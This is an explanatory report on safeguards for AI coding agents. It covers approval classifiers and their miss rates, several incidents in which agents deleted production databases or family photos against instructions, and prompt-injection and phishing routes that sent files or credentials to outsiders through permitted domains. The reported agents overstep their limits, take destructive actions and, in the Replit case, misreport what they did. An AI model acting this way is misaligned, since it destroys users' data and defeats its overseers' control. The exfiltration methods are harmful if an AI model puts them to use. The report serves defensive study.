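The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reassesses the same information step by step. It checks for harms such as data leaks, mass deletions and weakened security settings, and checks whether the user authorised the specific action. For example, a request to clean up old branches doesn't authorise Claude to delete a batch of branches from a shared server.

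When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can try a safer approach. An interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

### How Auto-review differs

Auto-review considers only requests that already need approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox or reaching a blocked site. Actions the sandbox allows run without review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review. It denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

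OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript that includes relevant tool outputs, and that it can make read-only checks. It therefore has more evidence than Claude Code's classifier, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Neither the reviewer nor the classifier receives the main agent's hidden reasoning.

Auto-review can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions when its policy allows them. It approves high-risk actions only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them. It denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

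### Published error rates

The table shows error rates that Anthropic and Trębacz and colleagues have published. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the sizes of their test sets.

| Reviewer | Test set | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto mode | Real actions in which Claude went beyond what staff had authorised | 52 | 17% wrongly allowed |
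| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send out data | 1,000 | 5.7% wrongly allowed |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% wrongly allowed |
| Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | Not given | 0.9% denied |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | Not given | 9.7% wrongly allowed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Not given | 0.7% wrongly allowed |
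| Auto-review | Hard runs from MonitoringBench, where denying any action in a run counts as a catch | Not given | 3.9% wrongly allowed |

The 17% figure is the most realistic measure of missed danger, but it rests on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier in this test, but the current default is Sonnet 5.

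The 0.9% figure for Auto-review treats the users' approvals as correct, but users approve nearly everything, so some of its denials may have been right. The 0.7% figure covers only injections that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and data tampering, the share wrongly allowed rose to 9.8%, although they considered most of the misses too minor to block.

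Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude models in auto mode with GPT-5.6 Sol using Auto-review. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this gap came from the models themselves. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

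OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which its agents had operated without that review. CyberScoop quotes the company as concluding that Auto-review would have flagged many dangerous actions.

Auto mode has done worse in independent tests. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests for work on computer systems. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, or 81%. Auto mode never sends some of these actions to the classifier, but among those it does send, the miss rate was still 70.3%. A miss rate measured on one kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

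### Harm hidden behind an ordinary command

Reviewers also struggle with commands such as `npm test`, which run whatever the project's files define. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which the routine clean-up command `make clean` deletes the source code and its history.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent without any approval step, though that agent ran in a different harness. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier, so Anthropic's own model might do better.

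Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, runs each command in a container without network access before deciding whether to approve it. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A reviewer model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper restores the container to its earlier state if the reviewer model rejects the command. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier in Claude Code with Caper and kept the same models, the harm rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. In their own harness, Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

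Caper works only where the harness can undo an action. It cannot take back an email or restore a deleted cloud database, so it has to keep the network closed or simulate the outside service. A single trial run also cannot show everything a program might do later.

### A worked example with 1,000 requests

Suppose Ana's team sends 1,000 requests to a reviewer, and ten of them are dangerous. A reviewer with auto mode's published miss rate of 17% would approve about two of the ten. It would also block about four of the 990 safe requests at auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%. A user who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, would approve about nine of the ten.

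Without a sandbox, one of the two missed commands could erase Ana's home folder, and the other could send her cloud credentials to a stranger. Claude Code's sandbox would protect the home folder, and it would keep the credentials from being sent unless the classifier had also approved the destination. The classifier's approval of a site applies only to that one command. Even in the sandbox, either command could destroy uncommitted work in the project.

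Codex's sandbox lets most actions run without approval, but its limits no longer apply to a command that Auto-review approves to run outside it. To contain a wrongly approved command, a team would have to run Codex in a container or virtual machine whose limits no approval can change.

### Where a fixed limit does better

Reviewer models let agents work much longer without interruption. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all the checks, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may be worse for someone who reads every command carefully.

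Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

Even a clear instruction is less dependable than a deny rule, because a model has to interpret it. If a user tells Claude not to push code to the shared server, auto mode's classifier treats this as a reason to block any push. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen, since Claude Code applies these rules in every mode without consulting the classifier.

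Some companies combine these approaches. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use auto mode but block the most dangerous commands outright, including ones that delete whole folders. At the payroll company Gusto, the engineer Chad Kunsman uses auto mode for routine work but checks each tool call by hand when Claude changes production systems.

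## Production systems deleted by coding agents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a business's production database after the user, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. A production database holds the real data behind a working service. Developers normally try out changes on a separate development database filled with test data. Replit runs a website where people describe an app in ordinary language and an agent builds it. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies.

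### The Replit deletion

Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with the agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the production system should change, and according to SaaStr he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries returned no results. It then ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

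When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked, according to Fortune (2025). This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question. The IT news site The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that such a new app counted as production. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible".

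The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature wouldn't work in this case. Lemkin recovered the data, and neither Fortune nor SaaStr mentions any records that stayed lost. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its confident answer was probably a guess.

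Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, explains how such a rollback can work. Neon keeps a history of the database for a set period. If a user wants to see the app as it was three days ago, Replit requests a branch, a version of the database from that exact moment. Neon can create the branch without copying all the data, and the user can test it without touching the live database.

### Why the freeze did not hold

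The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit had no setting to enforce it, and the agent's database connection still had permission to delete records, so the database would accept deletions as it would have before the freeze.

Lemkin also hadn't realised that the app's preview and live versions shared a database. Even without a freeze, any mistake the agent made while testing could have damaged real records.

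Several ordinary limits would have helped, but they protect against different things:

| Limit | Likely effect in the Replit case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | The agent would have deleted test data | Changes can still reach production when the user publishes the app |
| Read-only account for production | The database would have refused the deletion | The agent can still read live data and pass it on |
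| Delayed deletion | It would have helped only if it covered the records inside a database as well as the database itself | Somebody has to notice before the delay ends |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | The deletion would have gone ahead, but Lemkin could have restored the data | Changes since the last backup, and the time the service is down |

Separate databases fit this case best because the agent could have kept working, whereas with only a read-only account it couldn't have built an app that stores anything. Backups are still necessary because people and faulty programs also delete data, but they may be incomplete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

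### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. NDTV reported that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

The separation depends on which credentials each environment receives. An app connects to its database using a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which contains the address and password. According to Replit's current documentation, this setting points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The agent can read production data only through a read replica, a continually updated copy that doesn't accept changes.

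The agent's work can still affect live data when the user publishes the app. If the agent removes a column of phone numbers from the development database, publishing would delete that column and every customer's number from production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of production with the changes applied, and waits for approval. The user has to read these warnings carefully, because if the agent has only renamed the column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the data.

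Replit took almost a year to remove one older source of shared databases. Copying an app used to copy its `DATABASE_URL` too, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

Rolling back an app on Replit now leaves its databases unchanged by default, according to Replit's page on checkpoints. The user can choose to include the development database in the rollback, but has to restore the production database separately.

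### PocketOS and the token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

PocketOS kept a separate staging environment, a copy of its system for testing, and the agent was working there. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The agent searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one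 request to Railway, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The guess did harm because the token also worked in production. PocketOS had separated the two environments, but that didn't protect production from anyone who held the token.

Crane blamed Railway for offering no way to limit tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway did let users limit a token to one project or environment, and a token limited to staging could not have affected production. But Abdelwahab doesn't describe any ordinary token that could only manage web addresses.

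The agent also had written rules, and the one it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume at a hosting provider is far more destructive, but it isn't a Git command. The agent acknowledged that it should have asked anyway. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advisory and that the provider's own systems have to enforce the limits. A sandbox could also have stopped this request. For example, Codex's default network block would have prevented a shell command from reaching Railway.

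### Deletions that one route can undo and another cannot

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but a deletion made through the API took effect immediately.

Railway knew about this difference before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help recovering a volume that had disappeared on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that API deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The design made some sense when people used the dashboard and well-tested scripts used the API. Like a person, an agent makes unplanned decisions, but it often acts through the API.

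The same gap exists on personal computers, where files deleted from the desktop usually go to the Trash but files deleted by a shell command don't. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) recounts how the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop. The agent used shell commands to delete a folder holding 15 years of family photos. Davidov got them back only because Apple's iCloud service keeps deleted files for 30 days.

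The agent could also delete PocketOS's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted its backups. Crane at first had to restore a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

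Railway recovered the missing data by Monday 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the customer's own backups had only looked unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say in the post which copy Railway used. The recovery took more than two days, which was too long to save the rental companies' weekend work.

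Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions made through the API can now be undone within 48 hours, like those made in the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. An agent that also has a shell and finds an old token on the disk can still call the API directly, as the one at PocketOS did, so his claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

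### Kiro and the AWS interruption

Amazon attributes a similar incident to its own staff. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the AWS interruption had lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this incident and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the AI work without human intervention.

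Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to an Amazon statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

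These explanations are mostly compatible. The newspaper's sources describe what Kiro did, while Amazon explains why Kiro was able to do it. Amazon doesn't deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a less drastic repair would have done no harm even with the broad role. Calling the cause "user error" accounts for the broad role but not for Kiro's choice of repair.

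Amazon and Docker disagree about whether an engineer with the same role would have done the same thing. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence, while Docker argues that a person would probably have checked with a colleague before deleting a whole environment to fix a small bug. Neither offers evidence, and both have a commercial interest in the answer, since Amazon sells Kiro and Docker sells sandboxes for agents.

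Amazon's reply also leaves the role of the authorisation prompt unclear. Either human review failed because somebody approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding it, or Kiro was misconfigured to run without the prompt. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, but that would guard against a careless engineer as well as an agent, so it isn't evidence for either explanation.

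The two sides also disagreed about the earlier incident. Amazon first called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### What incident reports cannot show

Docker counts at least ten public incidents involving six AI coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026. Such failures recur across products, but the count is little help in estimating how often they happen, because nobody has published how many hours agents worked with access to important data over the same period.

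If agents had worked ten million such hours, ten public incidents would mean one per million hours. If only one incident in a hundred became public, the true rate would be one per 10,000 hours. Most companies have little reason to publicise their own mistakes, and the Kiro incident stayed out of the news for about two months. Near misses, such as a deletion that a read-only account blocked, are even less likely to be reported.

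Companies may also disagree about which incidents to count. Fortune (2026) describes an internal Amazon document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference was removed before the meeting where staff were due to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI didn't cause it.

Comparing agents with people is harder still. Abdelwahab suggests that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. That is plausible, but he gives no figures. People with broad permissions also delete production data, and those accidents rarely make international news. A fair test would give engineers and agents the same permissions and the same repairs to make on copies of a production system, then count harmful deletions per completed repair.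 Counting deletions per hour would be misleading, because an agent may do an engineer's day of work in that time.

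## Files and credentials sent out through permitted connections in Claude's products

In January 2026, a security company showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send a user's files to a stranger even though its network filter worked as configured. The filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, where the stranger had an account. In February, during an internal test at Anthropic, Claude Code read cloud credentials and sent them out because an employee had pasted in a prompt asking it to do so.

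Anthropic described both cases in its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude. Outside researchers published their own report of the Cowork leak, but the details of the phishing exercise come only from Anthropic.

### Why the three products have different isolation

Anthropic chose each product's isolation according to which files the agent needs and how well its users can judge what it is doing.

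Code on claude.ai runs on Anthropic's servers. It can use files that the user uploads, and its own files disappear after the session. On individual plans it has some internet access by default, which Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes as access to approved sources of software packages, such as npm and GitHub.

Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer because it needs their files and tools, and its shell commands can optionally be run in a sandbox. At first, Anthropic relied only on approval prompts, because most programmers can read a shell command and judge its risk.

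Cowork also needs files from the user's computer, but Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to understand shell commands. It wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval, so it ran the first version of Cowork in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. According to Anthropic, the only host folders visible inside were the one the user had selected and `.claude`, which holds Claude's settings. Users can make a folder read-only, or let Claude edit files but not delete them. Their credentials stay in the host's password store. The virtual machine gets a session token with limited permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

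The harness originally ran inside the virtual machine too, so no program outside could exempt a command from the limits. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the harness to the host and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. One drawback is that, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the file tools in local sessions also run on the host, where the application's own checks restrict them to the connected folders. The same kind of check failed in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server.

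The virtual machine was also less separate from the host than Anthropic's account suggests. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that on Macs it had access to the host's entire disk, though ordinary accounts inside the virtual machine could not see it.

Companies raised a separate problem, that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so an administrator could collect Cowork's event logs afterwards but not watch it live.

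Most of this now applies only to older installations. Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. When a task needs a file from a connected folder, Claude fetches a copy through the desktop app.

### How Cowork sent files to an outsider's account

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Anthropic released Cowork, describes a demonstration in which a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a document found online. The uploaded document appears to contain instructions for analysing such files but also contains a hidden prompt injection.

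When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder, Claude reads the hidden text and follows it. The text supplies an API key from the attacker's account and tells Claude to upload the largest file to Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for use with Claude. Uploads go to the account that the key belongs to, so the attacker receives the file and can ask Claude questions about it. In the demonstration, the file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers, and Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

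The virtual machine blocked connections to almost every internet address. Its filter had to allow `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs it, but the filter didn't check whose key each request carried.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In another test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 still sent customer records out by the same route.

Anthropic lists the leak among the risks it missed, but security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same route in claude.ai on 25 October 2025, before Cowork existed. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that closing it had been a mistake. The route was still open when Cowork launched in January 2026.

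It also continued to work after the Cowork disclosure. In March, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described using it to take information from a user's past conversations on claude.ai. Anthropic had fixed the flaw that let an attacker hide instructions in a link to claude.ai but was still working on the remaining issues.

### The proxy that accepts only the session's token

Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox should only be able to communicate with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's fix for Cowork does roughly this. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes them on only if they carry the virtual machine's session token, so it rejects the request if Claude tries to upload a file with an attacker's key.

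The proxy also blocks headers (extra fields in a web request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Without this rule, code in the virtual machine might have used those servers to reach addresses that the machine's network filter blocks.

Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Files API upload made with the attacker's key from any developer's upload to their own account. Only the virtual machine has the information that the request came from a Cowork session belonging to someone other than the attacker.

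Code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with a check running inside it. In the newer cloud sessions, all traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and code inside can't reconfigure or bypass that proxy. The sandbox still holds session tokens, but they expire within hours.

### The phishing exercise with Claude Code

In February 2026, as part of a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like a routine list of setup steps, but one step was for Claude Code to read the file that holds credentials for Amazon's cloud services, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

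The 24 successes measure how reliably this one prompt worked after someone had run it, not how often employees would fall for such an email or how Claude would respond to a cruder prompt.

The attack got past the employee first and then the model. Claude's training against prompt injection teaches it to distrust instructions in files and web pages, but these instructions came from its user. Anthropic says a classifier would have had nothing unusual to catch, for the same reason. That seems too strong, since a classifier could treat sending credentials to an unfamiliar address as dangerous whoever asks. But one that gives weight to the user's consent could easily have let it through.

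Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have worked, either a file rule blocking access to the credentials or a network rule blocking the outside address. It doesn't say whether Claude Code's sandbox was on during the exercise. The sandbox's default settings would have given only partial protection, because they leave credential files readable and let the user approve new addresses. An employee who already trusted the email might have approved the outside address.

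Administrators can remove that choice with a setting, described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, that makes Claude Code refuse every address the company hasn't listed, without asking the user. Another setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading the credentials folder. This file rule still works if the attacker has an account on a permitted site, and the network rule still helps if the credentials are also stored somewhere nobody thought to block.

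After the exercise, researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Rules by domain, account and type of request

An allowlist of addresses controls which servers the agent can contact, but not which customer of a service receives the data or what the service does with it. When Anthropic allowed `api.anthropic.com`, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain gives the agent every function available there.

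Suppose Ana's company keeps documents on a storage service at `files.example`, where anyone can open an account. Her agent has a token for the company's account. The company could apply one of three rules:

- **Domain:** the agent may contact only `files.example`.
- **Account:** the agent may contact only `files.example`, and each request must carry the company's token.
- **Type of request:** the agent may contact only `files.example`, and may only download.

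| What the agent tries to do | Domain rule | Account rule | Download-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a company template | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Save a finished report to the company's account | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send a client's file to an unknown website | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Upload a client's file with an outsider's key | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
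| Share a file in the company's account with an outsider | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Open an outsider's page on `files.example`, with a client's details in the web address | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The Cowork leak matches the fourth row. The account rule stops the leak and still lets Ana's agent save reports, so it fits better than the download-only rule.

But the token only identifies the account making a request. Anthropic's fix works for Files API uploads because that same account receives the data. On a service where one customer can share files with another, the agent can use the company's valid token to share a file with an outsider. Blocking this also requires a rule about sharing.

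The last row is harder to block because opening a page also sends information. If `files.example` gives page owners a log of the addresses visitors requested, the outsider can read the client's details there. The company would have to restrict which pages the agent can open, or check that the addresses contain nothing private.

Account and request rules are also harder to enforce. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt a request before it can check the token or distinguish an upload from a download. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt requests, so companies that want to inspect the contents have to supply their own proxy.

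The service that receives a request can help by checking which account it uses. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how a company's proxy can add a list of approved organisations to each request. Anthropic's servers then refuse any account outside those organisations, including one that uses an API key. This solves the problem with Cowork uploads, where the servers had no way to identify which accounts the company permitted. It can't protect traffic that doesn't pass through the company's proxy, such as requests from a sandbox on Anthropic's servers.

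### What address filtering prevents and what it misses

Address filtering is still worthwhile because it blocks most destinations. An attacker can register a new domain at any time, but an allowlist blocks it without anyone having to recognise it as malicious. To get data out, the attacker must find a permitted service that accepts the data and makes it available to them.

Large shared services often give attackers a way to receive data through a permitted domain. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` may let data out. Willison describes a flaw in Superhuman AI, an email product that allowed images to load from `docs.google.com`. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can record data in a request's URL. An injected instruction could therefore make the app send private emails to an attacker's form when it tried to load an image.

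Some default allowlists include services built to record incoming requests. Google's coding tool Antigravity restricted its browser to approved domains, but the default list included `webhook.site`, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

Data can leak even when a rule limits which exact addresses a tool may open. Claude's web-fetching tool could open addresses that the user had supplied, that appeared in search results, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched, but not ones that Claude made up. Researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the sequence of links Claude chose spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. This resembles a leak Lampson described in 1973, in which a program passes on data through the pattern of files it opens. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

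An allowlist also assumes that the permitted services remain trustworthy, and OpenAI's agents took one over during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

For confidential work, Anthropic recommends starting with network access off and adding package sources or specific domains only as needed. Claude can still build a spreadsheet or analyse uploaded data offline, though it can't install new packages. Anthropic's help page says turning network access off eliminates the risk of leaks from the sandbox, but the setting doesn't cover MCP connections. If Ana has connected an email account that can send messages, an injected instruction could still lead Claude to email a client's file to a stranger.

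## Credential proxies that let an agent use a key without holding it

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code could send out the cloud credentials only because they were in a file it could read. A credential proxy keeps the real key outside the sandbox and adds it to the agent's requests as they leave, so the agent can use the key without having a copy to leak.

### Where secrets leak

Developers often give an agent a key through an environment variable or a configuration file. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, describes attackers manipulating agents into printing those variables or opening those files. Either action puts the key in the model's context, as does a user pasting it into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that further copies can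 end up in conversation history, logs, saved memory, error messages and the code that the agent writes. Most of these are meant to keep text for later use, so it is hard to be sure that every copy has been deleted.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured credential leaks in skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. The researchers sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP as of 12 February 2026. Keyword searches flagged about half of the sample. Closer analysis of the text and code narrowed these to 3,156, and runs in a sandbox with fake credentials narrowed them to 1,427. Three reviewers then confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They classed 83 as malicious and the other 437 as careless.

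At that rate, the whole marketplace would contain about 5,200 leaking skills. The true number may be higher because the first search could find only skills that mention credentials in expected ways.

Debugging messages that print a credential made up 73.5% of the accidental problems. In an ordinary program, such a message usually goes to the developer's screen or a log file, but an agent's harness adds it to the conversation. The credential then reaches the model and anyone who can get the model to repeat it.

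The security company GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files in public code on GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). The most common kinds it found were Google API keys and connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which can include the password. Popular setup guides often tell users to put keys directly in these configuration files. Kenney and colleagues caution that an earlier GitGuardian total depended on what the company's detectors recognise and how it handles duplicates, and the same applies here.

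### One request, step by step

Suppose Ana asks her agent to open a pull request, a proposed change to the code, for her `shop` project on GitHub. With a credential proxy that makes all the useful checks, the request would go like this:

1. GitHub's command-line tool looks for a token in the sandbox and finds a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`. It puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header.
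2. The proxy identifies the agent, for example by a session token that accompanies the request.
3. The proxy checks that this agent may contact GitHub and may perform this operation. It can recognise the operation from the request's method (here POST, which submits data) and the path in the web address.
4. The proxy fetches Ana's real token from a store outside the sandbox and substitutes it for the placeholder.
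5. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
6. The proxy searches GitHub's reply for the token, masks any copy and returns the rest to the agent. This matters because some services repeat the request's headers in their error messages.

### Why the proxy has to decrypt web traffic

An ordinary proxy passes on encrypted web traffic without being able to read it, so it could not find the placeholder or replace it. *Agent Vault*, the secrets-management company Infisical's launch post for its credential proxy, explains how the proxy reads the traffic. When the agent's software tries to connect to a service, the proxy answers in the service's place with a certificate it has made for that address. The software accepts the certificate because someone has configured it to trust the proxy's certificate authority, which issued it. The proxy decrypts the request, adds the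 key and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service, whose certificate it checks in the normal way.

The operator needs to protect the proxy at least as carefully as the keys. Someone who took control of the proxy could use every key available to it and read private documents in the replies. Someone who stole the certificate authority's private key could impersonate any website to software that trusts that authority.

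Infisical's Agent Proxy, which the company has since replaced with a new version of Agent Vault, limited the second risk. Infisical kept the main private key on its own server and gave each proxy a certificate valid for seven days. The certificates the proxy made for individual websites lasted 24 hours. Infisical also recommends running the proxy on a different machine from the agent.

Agent Vault uses an environment variable to direct traffic to the proxy, but an agent can ignore that variable, as programs could with Codex's first network block on Windows. An agent that bypasses the proxy has only the placeholder key, which GitHub would reject. But it could send out other data unfiltered and unrecorded, so Infisical advises blocking all outbound connections except those to the proxy.

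These proxies also work only for web requests. PostgreSQL uses a different protocol, so they can't handle PostgreSQL credentials, the second most common kind of secret in GitGuardian's count. Infisical has a separate service for databases, in which the agent connects to a local port and a gateway at the other end adds the password.

### Docker Sandboxes, Agent Vault and OpenShell compared

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes with limits on files, network access and credentials. The table compares its proxy with Agent Vault and the proxy in Docker Sandboxes.

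| | Docker Sandboxes | Agent Vault | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the real key stays | The host's password store, or a protected file on Linux computers without one | Infisical's secret store | A gateway outside the sandbox |
| What the agent has | A placeholder | A placeholder or nothing, plus a session token for the proxy | A placeholder |
| Where the proxy inserts the key | Headers of HTTPS requests | A header, or in place of the placeholder | Headers and web addresses |
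| How network rules limit requests | By website | By website, method and start of the path | By website, method, path and the program making the request |
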